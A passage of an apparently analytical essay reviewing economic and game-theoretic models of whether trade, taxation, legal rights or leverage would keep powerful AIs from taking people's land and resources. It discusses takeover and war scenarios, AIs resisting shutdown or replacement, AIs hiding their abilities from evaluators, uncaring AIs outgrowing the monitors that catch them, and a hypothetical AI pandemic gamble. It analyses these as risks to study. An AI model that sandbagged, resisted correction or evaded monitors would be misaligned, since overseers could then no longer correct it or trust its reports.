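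Many real households own very little, so this would help them only if governments shared the gains. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income or treating computing power as a public resource. But Smith worries that AI might one day demand to own its own means of production. If it did, people would lose the income from machines and have to live on their wages and whatever land and savings AI let them keep.

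## When would a stronger machine take instead of trade?

A machine that gained little from our work might still leave us our land and savings if taking them would do it more harm than good. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that this could often happen, even with a superintelligence that did not value human welfare. His example is an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy from the people who own it or steal. Thompson asks what the AI would do if people could punish theft, if they could only run away, if they could do neither, and if the AI had just one chance to rob them.

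### Punishment and escape

People might be able to punish the AI for stealing by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI would prefer stealing to buying unless it expected to be punished, so the outcome depends on whether people would really punish it. If a theft costs them 50 and punishing it costs 30, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, will buy. If punishing it costs 80, they won't, and the AI will steal.

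Thompson compares this to the way societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. But an AI could exploit this tolerance by stealing 20 at a time, so that no single theft justified spending 30 to punish it. People would then have to punish some thefts at a loss to discourage the rest, as a shop does when it prosecutes someone for stealing a bar of chocolate.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move to nearby territory ruled by equally strong AIs. An AI that took everything would drive people away and lose whatever they would have produced, so a patient AI would take little enough that they stayed. It would never pay for the zinc, but competition between AIs would limit how much each one took. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

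The option to leave would protect people only if the AIs competed for them and wanted what they produce. The AIs might agree not to compete, like employers who agree not to hire each other's staff. In Thompson's model, people who leave take some of their productive capacity with them, so the AI is worse off without them. But an AI that wanted their land rather than their output would be better off if they left.

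### Taxing people

People with nowhere to go would be at the mercy of a single ruler. Here Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory will treat its people better than bandits who are passing through. If the settled bandit takes the whole harvest this year, the farmers will plant less next year, so he has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in what they produce.

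Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything at once, and s what it can take in each later year. Let T be the tax it could collect every year instead. Its patience, δ, is how much it values a unit next year compared with a unit now, and lies between 0 and 1. Taxing people for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T / (1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI will therefore tax people if:

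δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a patience of 0.9 would get 400 by taxing people and 190 by taking everything, so it would tax them. With a patience of 0.5, it would get 80 by taxing and 110 by taking everything, so it would take everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan and can have backups. But an AI that could live forever might still expect to lose power. If it thought it had a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival or a newer model, it should value next year's tax at no more than 0.6 times this year's, which is below the threshold.

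Thompson also warns against making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed to stop them from seeking power or resisting shutdown. In his model, a short-sighted ruler takes everything. But this is a danger only if the AI is already a ruler. A short-sighted AI that people could still punish would have less reason to spend years trying to gain power.

The result depends even more on s. Thompson assumes that the AI would always get less each year after robbing people than by taxing them, because people who have lost everything produce less. But an AI that had taken the mines could use robots to work them. The table shows how the threshold changes as s rises, with S still at 100 and T at 40.

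| Yearly gain after taking everything (s) | Patience needed to tax instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.5 |

Patience is always less than 1, so once s reaches 40, no AI is patient enough to prefer taxing. Above 40, the long time horizon that Thompson finds reassuring would give the AI a stronger reason to get rid of people. If s is 60, for example, an AI with a patience of 0.9 gains 240 more by taking everything than by taxing, and an AI with a patience of 0.99 gains 2,040 more.

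Thompson argues that people would stay useful because they would keep a comparative advantage in mundane work. But that advantage would protect them only while their work was worth more to the AI than the land and energy they used.

He also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, because people would invest more if they trusted it not to take the proceeds. Kings have sometimes done this, but they usually had parliaments or creditors who could make trouble if a king broke his word. An all-powerful AI would have to persuade people that it would keep a promise nobody could enforce.

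Thompson accepts that such a ruler might enslave people, but argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this made the slaves more productive, so self-interest would prevent gratuitous cruelty. The history of the Caribbean sugar islands suggests that this depends on how much it costs to replace people. For much of the eighteenth century, many planters there wanted their estates to last but still worked people to death, because they found it cheaper to buy newly captured Africans than to keep the people they had already enslaved alive and healthy.

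### Payment in advance

Even an AI with only one chance to rob people might pay them instead. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People who expect robbers can produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance, because it couldn't steal what people hadn't yet produced.

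Whether the AI paid would depend on how patient it was and what else it could do. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, while ignoring people and doing something else would be worth 30 now. The AI would pay if it valued a unit on delivery at 0.6 or more of a unit now. If the alternative were worth 45, that threshold would rise to 0.9. Below the threshold, the AI would ignore people and leave them living at subsistence level.

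Thompson says that people do worse in each of his four cases than in the one before, but in his own payoffs, people who get paid in advance do as well as those who can punish theft, and better than those who pay tax. He may be a little too pessimistic about how people fare in his model, but he also seems too optimistic about their power to refuse work. Withholding work is a strike, which succeeds only if enough people join it and the employer needs them. The AI could also force people to work, or take resources that exist without human work, such as zinc in the ground.

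Thompson thinks the worst outcome would happen only if the AI were impatient and people could neither punish it nor escape from it. But apart from punishment, all these protections work only while the AI wants what people produce. He suggests that if an AI needed nothing from people, they could bribe it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

### Would legal rights make peace pay?

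*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AIs of roughly human ability, which might win or lose a fight against humanity. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlapped with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner would want to replace it. The AI would then have a reason to resist, and the government would probably help the owner.

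They describe this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. If people attack, they shut the AI down, retrain it or take complete control of it. If the AI attacks, it tries to permanently stop people from pursuing their goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | Both get 1,000 | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | Both get 3,000 |

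If the AI ignores people, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. People do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein say that the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, for example, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape.

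The threat of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expected people to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs improved. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might then give people a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

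Courts could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue, but they could enforce billions of small bargains. A side that destroyed the other would lose all the bargains the two might have made later. Salib and Goldstein think this would make peace much more valuable than war.

Trade would have to be worth quite a lot to change the result. If trade added 1,000 to what each side got from peace, peace would be worth 4,000, still less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If trade added 3,000, peace would be worth 6,000, and each side would keep the peace only if it thought the chance of being attacked was below 50%. If trade added 8,000, that threshold would rise to about 86%.

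Trade can make peace attractive without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may help explain why countries with close economic ties fight less often. That may be true on average, but Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though each was one of the other's largest export markets.

Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine them for breaking the law. But AIs could spend their wealth on weapons or on computers that people couldn't reach. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger but argue that the incentive to keep trading would usually outweigh it.

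They think comparative advantage might keep people valuable even to some superintelligent AIs, but they don't extend the argument to AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Such AIs might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, also thinks people should give AIs property rights and other freedoms. He points out that people have different goals but mostly live in peace, because laws and social norms make violence and fraud a poor way to get what they want. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips would do better to buy them than steal them, since people might switch it off for stealing, and then it couldn't get any more.

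One critic replied that owning property would let this AI make more paperclips, but owning property and secretly starting a pandemic might let it make even more. AIs don't get ill, and if an AI with 100 units of wealth had a 60% chance of doubling them by starting a pandemic and a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything, it would end up with 120 units on average. Barnett argues that a pandemic would cause a recession and that the survivors would retaliate. These risks would probably deter most AIs while people still controlled the physical world, but a single AI that thought the gamble worthwhile could do enormous harm.

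The critic also pointed out that the AI could demand money for not starting a pandemic. Both sides would prefer payment to a pandemic, but another AI could make the same demand five minutes later.

Barnett argues that AIs would have less reason to harm people as people became weaker. Hardly anyone has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers today, because they don't control any major government. But hunter-gatherers once lived on nearly all the habitable land on Earth, and farmers and herders took most of it. Their land was just as useful even if their lack of power made them less of a threat.

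He gives a better reason for hope when he suggests that AIs might protect weaker agents because they expect newer AIs to overtake them. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves, but that expectation gives them no reason to protect chickens. The same reasoning would help us only if AIs thought of people as members of the same group.

Barnett also expects people to do better than wild animals because people can negotiate and may be able to enhance their own abilities. Negotiating helps, but it doesn't ensure good terms. An AI that could easily kill people might offer them only a painless death in return for not resisting.

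### Wars that both sides lose

Two sides sometimes go to war even when they can negotiate and would both lose by fighting, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon identified two main reasons for this. The sides may have private information about their strength, or they may be unable to make binding promises.

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars have come to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than simply a pursuit of victory. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) applies this approach to AI.

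Suppose people and an AI disagree about how to divide 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units. Each side can therefore expect 40 units on average from fighting, so both would prefer an even split of 50 each.

They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 units from war, and no division of 100 units can give both of them that much. They could compare their strength, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Revealing a strength can also destroy it. If an AI proved that it had a secret way into the army's computers, engineers would soon close that route.

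Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be especially likely between people and AIs. There has never been a war between them to learn from, and an AI's test scores are weak evidence of how well it would fight. Some people might also refuse to believe that they could lose to software, and so see no reason to offer it anything.

Two sides that agree about their chances of winning a war may still fight if one is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now and will have a 90% chance next year. A war now would decide who got the resources in both years but destroy 20 units in each.

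If people attack now, they can expect to get 72 units a year, or 144 over the two years. If they wait, the AI could expect to get 72 units from a war next year and won't accept less, so people will get at most 28 that year. Even if the AI let them have all 100 units this year, their total would be only 128. They therefore do better by attacking, even though the war destroys 40 units.

Both sides could do better if the AI promised people 60 units next year and kept that promise. But it will have no reason to keep it once it is stronger. The AI knows that people have a reason to attack now, so it might attack first.

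Goldstein argues that AI could cause unusually sudden shifts in power, because new abilities can appear abruptly in larger models and AIs might improve themselves. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow, though this would require people to halt AI development in time.

He also worries that a war with AIs would be hard to limit. Two countries may spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians, poison gas wouldn't hurt them, and their data centres may be in human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. But people and machines might also find limits that suited them better, such as not attacking a power grid they both depended on.

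Goldstein sets aside AIs that are much stronger than people, because they would lose very little in a war. But the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the peace they might offer. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 of the 100 units. The AI can expect about 98 units from war and people about 1, so any peace that both sides prefer to war would leave people with only 1 to 2 units.

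### Conflict over control

People and machines could also fight even if they don't want any of the same land, energy or materials. Suppose an AI on the Moon runs on sunlight and cares only about mathematics. People have no use for its computers, but they might fear what it will do later and want to be able to switch it off. The AI would want to make sure they couldn't. Only one side can have the final say over whether the AI stays on, so control can be a rival resource, like land.

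Control can be harder to bargain over than land because it affects who wins the next dispute. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Whoever held the high ground had a military advantage, so giving it up would have weakened that side in later negotiations. Similarly, an AI that accepted an off switch would have less power to resist later demands, as would people who let an AI improve itself.

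The people who decide to replace an AI may also not bear most of the risk. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the AI's owner would benefit from a better model, but an AI that fought back might attack anyone who could help the owner. A company might therefore take a risk that the public would refuse.

These conflicts depend on the two sides wanting different outcomes. An AI that cared only about mathematics might welcome a replacement that could prove more theorems.

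People might also be able to make shutdown less bad for the AI. They could promise to keep a copy and restart it later, or to let another system finish its work. They could also require a court's permission before anyone shut it down. These promises would give the AI less reason to resist, but only if it believed people would keep them after it had given up the power to fight.

### Trade and conquest in North America

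Europeans traded extensively with Native Americans, mainly for furs and deerskins. Massachusetts at one time accepted wampum, a kind of shell bead, as legal currency, and settlers bought large areas of land. But Europeans and their descendants also took most of the continent by force or under threat of it. Pessimists sometimes cite this conquest as evidence that the strong don't trade with the weak, but the history is more useful as evidence about when trade gives way to conquest.

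The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, relied on Native trappers and traders in what is now Canada. It wanted furs much more than farmland, and for about two centuries it mostly traded. Canada took over the company's territory in 1870 and wanted to fill the prairies with farms. The bison that the Plains peoples lived on were disappearing, and officials later withheld food from hungry communities to make them move to reserves.

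This is roughly what we would expect from Thompson's tax condition. While outsiders valued the land mostly for its furs, they gained by leaving Native people there to supply the furs. That changed once settlers could produce more from the land than Native people would sell.

Competition between stronger powers also helped Native nations for a time. The Iroquois Confederacy played Britain and France against each other, and both gave it gifts to keep its goodwill. After Britain defeated France in Canada in 1760, the British commander reduced gifts to Native nations. Several nations around the Great Lakes went to war against the British in 1763, and British officials later returned to a more generous policy. Native Americans could still harm the British by fighting, but they had lost much of the protection they had when two powers competed for their support.

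The Cherokee relied on legal rights. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. But settlers wanted the land for cotton and gold, and the federal government didn't protect it. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

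Rights may give the weaker side little protection. The Cherokee had property, treaties and a favourable court ruling, but still needed someone stronger to enforce them. If AIs became much stronger than people, our rights would last only as long as the AIs chose to respect them. This doesn't show that giving rights to AIs would be a mistake.

Peace treaties also failed when land became more valuable. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, whose work Thompson cites, argued that settlers relied more on force partly because a standing army let them pass the cost of fighting on to taxpayers. Fighting might be even cheaper for a machine with robot soldiers.

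The comparison with AI is far from exact. Diseases from Europe killed a very large share of Native Americans and made conquest much easier. The settlers, being human, also wanted land for many of the same reasons Native Americans did, and a machine might want less of it. But Native Americans could defeat the US Army in battle as late as 1876, and some US churches and politicians took their side. People facing a superintelligence might have neither advantage.

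## Does mutual benefit last once machines stop needing people?

The fur trade gave outsiders a reason to leave Native people on their land, but only while they wanted furs more than farmland. Mohseni asks how long trade could protect people from AI in the same way. He concludes that trade alone would keep us as well off as we were before AI only while AI needed us for a large enough part of its work. After that, we would stay as well off only if we could hurt AI or it cared about us.

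His argument has four premises:

1. The relationship is a mutualism only as long as it leaves people better off than they were before AI.
2. People are better off only if they have enough leverage over AI or AI is aligned enough with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose their leverage.
4. AI stays aligned enough only as long as something reliably penalises less aligned versions of it.

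If all four premises are true, very capable AI will benefit people only as long as someone keeps removing the versions that don't care about people. The first premise is a definition. Mohseni derives the second and fourth from a mathematical model, but he assumes the third, and most of his pessimism depends on it.

### The model

People and AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials there are. People get a share x, between 0 and 1, and AI gets the rest. People's payoff is:

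u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here e is about 2.718, and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources, so x was 1. Mohseni sets s at 1 for that period, which gives people a no-interaction baseline payoff of about 0.63.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive for people, perhaps through better crops and cheaper medicine. Then s is 5, and a fifth of the resources gives people the same payoff as they had before AI, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. With more than a fifth, they are better off.

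The AI has a goal of its own. How much of it the AI achieves depends on whether people get enough to keep working:

G(x) = κ(1 − x) if they do

G(x) = θκ(1 − x) if they don't

κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much it can achieve with one unit of resources. θ is its independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without us. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people has an independence of 0.7.

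The AI's overall payoff combines its own goal with how well people do:

u_A(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + αu_H(x)

α is the AI's alignment. At 0 it cares only about its own goal, and at 1 it cares only about people.

### How long exchange protects people

Take an AI that doesn't care about people at all. If it gives them a share x in return for their work, it achieves κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, it achieves κθ. It therefore gains from the exchange only if:

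x < 1 − θ

In the example, people need more than 20% of the resources, so both sides can gain only while independence is below 0.8. If independence is 0.7, any share for people between 20% and 30% leaves both better off. If it is 0.9, the AI will give people at most 10%, half of what they need. The limit would be lower if keeping people at work took more of the resources; if it took 30%, exchange would fail once independence passed 0.7.

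An AI's capability cancels out of this condition. Even a brilliant AI would have reason to give us a large share of its resources if it couldn't repair its own power lines, and a mediocre AI would have no such reason if it could manage without us. The condition also explains why comparative advantage isn't enough to sustain mutual benefit. An AI won't give up 20% of its resources to keep someone who adds only 5% to its output.

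Even an AI that depended completely on people might leave them worse off than they were before AI. Suppose that people would get half their pre-AI payoff if the two sides failed to agree. An AI with all the bargaining power could offer them 7.6% of the resources, which would leave them no worse off than if they refused. If that was enough to keep them working, they would end up with half their pre-AI payoff.

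Mohseni solved the model for about 16,000 combinations of values. In 62% of them, some division of resources would have left both sides above their baselines even if the AI didn't care about people, but the bargain produced such a division in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they aren't forecasts. Competition between AIs for human workers would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ.

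People might also be able to damage the AI if talks failed. If they could destroy a fraction γ of what it could produce, it would give them up to 1 − θ + γ to reach a deal. With γ at 0.1, the limit on independence in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If the AI were fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. Mohseni wouldn't call this mutualism, since the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

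He expects this kind of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more productive, because the same damage would matter less to it. Destroying 5 units of output would remove half of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, but only 5% for one with a capability of 100. That seems right for a fixed amount of damage, such as the loss of one building. It is less clear for a power cut, which might stop the same fraction of a large AI's work as of a small one's. That kind of leverage depends mainly on whether people can still cut the power.

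Mohseni also assumes, rather than derives from his model, that AI's independence will rise with its capability, as will its bargaining power and the harm people would suffer in a conflict. He expects AI to stop depending on people once it can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. This seems plausible in the long run, but data centres still need technicians, and he allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

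The paper is also a preprint, so other researchers may not have checked it yet. Mohseni says he used Claude to help with the mathematics and the writing, and that he reviewed the proofs himself. The limit on exchange, at least, takes only a few lines to check.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Once the AI can do everything without us, only its care for us or our ability to damage it can keep us at our baseline. If we can't damage it, an AI with a capability of 10 that leaves us a fifth of the resources gives up about 2 units of its goal, and we get a payoff of 0.63. It prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63α is more than 2(1 − α), where α is the weight it puts on our payoff, so α must be above 0.76. An AI with a capability of 100 gives up 20 units, so α must be above 0.97.

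These are minimums that hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI had all the bargaining power, the requirements would be 0.84 and 0.98.

The minimum alignment of 0.97 depends on the units used to measure people's payoff, so the high number doesn't by itself mean the requirement is almost impossible to meet. The model uses a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, the minimum for a capability of 100 would be 0.24 instead of 0.97, although the AI would behave in exactly the same way.

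In relative terms, the AI must value our being as well off as before at more than a fifth of everything it could achieve by keeping all the resources for itself, because a fifth is the share we need in the example. This can seem much stricter than the idea that an AI with a Dyson sphere would spare Earth's sunlight if it cared about us even a billionth as much as about its other projects. Both follow the same rule, but Earth needs less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

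The requirement rises towards 1 only if the AI's goal is insatiable. If such an AI becomes able to achieve ten times as much with each hectare, it gives up ten times as much by leaving one to us, so its care for us must grow as fast as its abilities. In cases where the AI was highly independent and people were in a weak position, Mohseni found a median requirement of 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 when it didn't.

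Training might also make an AI care about something that only roughly tracks how people are doing, such as how satisfied they say they are. If this measure rose only half as much as people's real payoff, an AI with an alignment of 0.97 would act like one with an alignment of 0.94, which would no longer be enough at a capability of 100.

### Getting from dependence to independence

People who expect to lose their leverage might stop AI development even when continuing could benefit both sides. Suppose the present arrangement gives people 30 units and the AI 20. A more capable AI could produce 1,000, and if it gave people 100 of those, both sides would gain. But once it no longer needed people, it would give them only 10. People would therefore do better to stop development and keep their 30.

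This is the commitment problem that Fearon identified as a cause of war, although here nobody has to fight. A promise that the AI couldn't break would solve it. Mohseni recommends soon finding ways to enforce such promises, because people will have less to bargain with later and a much smarter AI might find a way around the enforcement.

Making an AI somewhat kinder can make people more likely to halt a development that could have benefited both sides. In one example, they halt it in 65% of cases when the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86% when its alignment is 0.8. A fairly kind AI gives people such a good deal now that they have more to lose by letting it become independent. These halts disappear only once alignment passes about 0.995.

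In the example, humanity is a single player that can call a halt. Real decisions to halt would involve many governments and companies, and some might expect to gain from continuing even if most people lost. Halts, including justified ones, may therefore be rarer than in the model.

People would also need to know when to halt, and a capable AI might not want them to find out. Suppose an AI gains 100 if it is allowed to continue and loses 20 by hiding its abilities, and evaluators catch 70% of the AIs that hide them. Hiding then gains it 30 on average, more than the 20 it loses. If evaluators caught 85%, the average gain would be only 15, and the AI would show its abilities.

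In this model, aligned and misaligned AIs both hide their abilities, so catching an AI hiding them doesn't show that it is misaligned. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since otherwise people would stop trusting low scores. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to appear less capable.

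The conclusion applies only to AIs that want to keep operating and don't mind deceiving people to do so. Some AI models stopped resisting shutdown when Google DeepMind's researchers told them that a better system would replace them, and these models might have had nothing to hide. Developers could also train AI to value honesty about its abilities for its own sake, a possibility the theoretical model leaves out.

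#### Which AIs spread

A caring AI gives up resources that a less caring one keeps. If AIs spread in proportion to what they keep, the less caring ones take over unless the average penalty they face is larger than what they save, as with the soybean's bacteria.

Developers may use AIs to catch other AIs, which makes the outcome depend on how common the bad ones already are. Suppose caring AIs give people 20% of their resources. They also act as monitors, and when they make up nearly the whole population, they catch 80% of uncaring AIs and take half the resources of each one they catch. The average penalty is then 40%, so uncaring AIs lose out. But as uncaring AIs spread, fewer honest monitors remain. If x_a is the share that caring AIs give away, σ is the fraction of resources that monitors take and q₀ is their initial chance of catching an offender, the tipping point is:

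z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀)

In the example, where z is 0.5, uncaring AIs die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it. If the monitors' initial chance of catching them fell to 50%, the tipping point would drop to 20%. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch.

One very caring AI wouldn't be enough to keep people above their baseline either. If all AIs cared about people somewhat, each would prefer that another AI supported them. The most caring AIs would support people first and so grow more slowly, until they could no longer provide enough.

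For now, developers and customers decide which models spread. The selection result is therefore a warning about a later stage, when AIs own a lot and people can't easily see how the AIs use it.

#### Which people keep their leverage

Leverage over an AI belongs to whoever controls something it needs and can't get elsewhere. If an AI needs technicians and any of ten towns can supply them, the towns will undercut one another until none is better off than if it had refused, however badly the AI needs technicians. But the only company able to build a crucial chip-making machine could demand a high price, and so could the ten towns if they agreed to bargain together.

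In Mohseni's example, 5% of people control the AI's chips and the supply chain behind them. They stay above their baseline without any care from the AI until its independence passes 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when its independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because he assumes that most people would have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. That seems realistic, but it could change if they organised.

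Controlling chips could protect people from AI, but mostly the people who controlled the chips. Everyone else's safety would depend on how that group treated them.

### Objections to the model

One objection is that AI will make the economy so productive that people will need only a tiny share of it. The table shows how much this could help, assuming that keeping people at work takes no more than the share they need to reach their baseline.

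| Capability | Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need | Exchange fails once independence passes | Minimum alignment at full independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 50 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.76 |

If resources become more useful to people as fast as they become more useful to AI, exchange lasts longer and the required alignment stops rising. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to leave them even 0.2%. He also doubts that human needs can keep shrinking, because everyone needs some land, food and energy.

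His reply is right about an AI that doesn't care about us at all, but the objection is stronger against his claim that near-perfect alignment will be necessary. People will always need food, but growing it could take a tiny share of all resources if machines got most of their resources from space. An AI would then need to care about our welfare only enough to spend a very small part of its total effort on it.

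Another objection is that an AI that doesn't need us could leave us alone. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that wants nothing we have, but an AI with an insatiable goal would have a reason to outbid us for land and energy.

People may also want more than their old standard of living. If they want to be able to correct the AI, even an AI with a limited goal has a reason to object, and the better their oversight works, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Suppose people put a weight of 0.3 on having this control and 0.7 on consumption, and the AI's goal is worth 0.8 to it. If full control gave people a 50% chance of correcting the AI, it would need an alignment of at least 0.57 to accept this, and at least 0.73 if they were certain to correct it.

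This is a good reply to the claim that a satiable AI could never have a serious conflict with us. But losing control over a machine that keeps to itself is much less bad than losing the land we live on, and many people might accept the loss of control.

A third objection is that laws and other institutions would protect us. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, has argued that people could live on retirement income from what they own, as long as they and the AIs accepted the same law. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights also relies on institutions. Mohseni replies that trade gives AIs a reason to respect such laws only while they can gain from trading with us. Once we have no leverage, either another AI would have to enforce the laws or the AIs' own design would have to make them obey. In the first case we would depend on the enforcing AI's care for us, and he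 counts the second as a form of alignment.

That last step makes the conclusion almost true by definition. An AI might keep its promises because of how its developers built it, without caring whether people did well, just as an honest debtor repays a bank he dislikes. AIs might also uphold property law to protect themselves from one another, which would protect our property too. They could probably exclude us from that law easily, as Americans did the Cherokee, but they might hesitate if each feared being excluded next. His reply shows that a law needs someone willing and able to enforce it, but not that the enforcer has to care about us.

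If AI remains a tool, the danger comes from the people who control it. In the model, α then stands for how much those people care about everyone else.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies and governments might also stop needing people, even if no AI had goals of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve us partly because we vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because they can't run without our work. The money we spend also comes mostly from somebody having needed our work. In the US economy, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour.

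Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep his soldiers loyal. If AI supplied the tax revenue and did the work of officials and soldiers, a government could neglect its citizens without running out of money or facing a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

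Norway is an encouraging exception. It found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was already a democracy, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth, but it isn't evidence that they would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens.

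Culture may have had a similar safeguard. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AIs could sustain and spread such a belief, it could outlast the people it harmed.

Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If machines took most jobs, the government could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

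#### Would everyone lose power?

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a critic argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. If AIs owned nothing, all income would go to the machines' owners. If AIs did earn wages, those wages might fall to the cost of running them because more AIs would be so easy to make, and governments could tax whatever was left. The machines' owners would also still decide which films and ideas to fund.

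The critic finds it especially hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and if their AIs were honest, they could ask them where things were heading and agree to stop. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

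This is a good objection to the claim that *all* people would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who don't own data centres. Leaders may also lose their influence while keeping their titles. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. However, kings lost much of that power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of people losing power without noticing.

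The critic also expects people to have time to respond, because the harm would build up slowly. They could do a lot if they noticed it and acted while companies still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. Once they were poor and machines had replaced the police, though, knowing what had gone wrong might not help them much.

The notes also include a version that the critic finds more plausible than expected. It requires the AIs to be somewhat misaligned, but not to seek power. About 20 companies compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and sometimes spend resources on the AIs' own projects. Users who allow this get ahead of those who don't, so people come to believe that it's harmless. People prefer AIs that play down the risks, and the few who object gradually lose wealth and status.

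#### Would people resist?

Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of scenario portrays people as too passive and leaves out reactions that could slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and striking screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička expects AI to create both loyalists, whose incomes depend on it, and radicals, who have lost their jobs to it. Countries would also take different paths, because European welfare states and the Chinese Communist Party would handle mass unemployment differently from the United States.

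He is probably right that people wouldn't accept all this quietly. But his examples also show why the timing of their resistance matters. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios still needed scripts. The machine-breakers had less success. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, though those soldiers were people and might have refused to fire. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government whose machines could predict a protest, stop it before it grew, and be relied on to obey.

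### Competition between AI-run states

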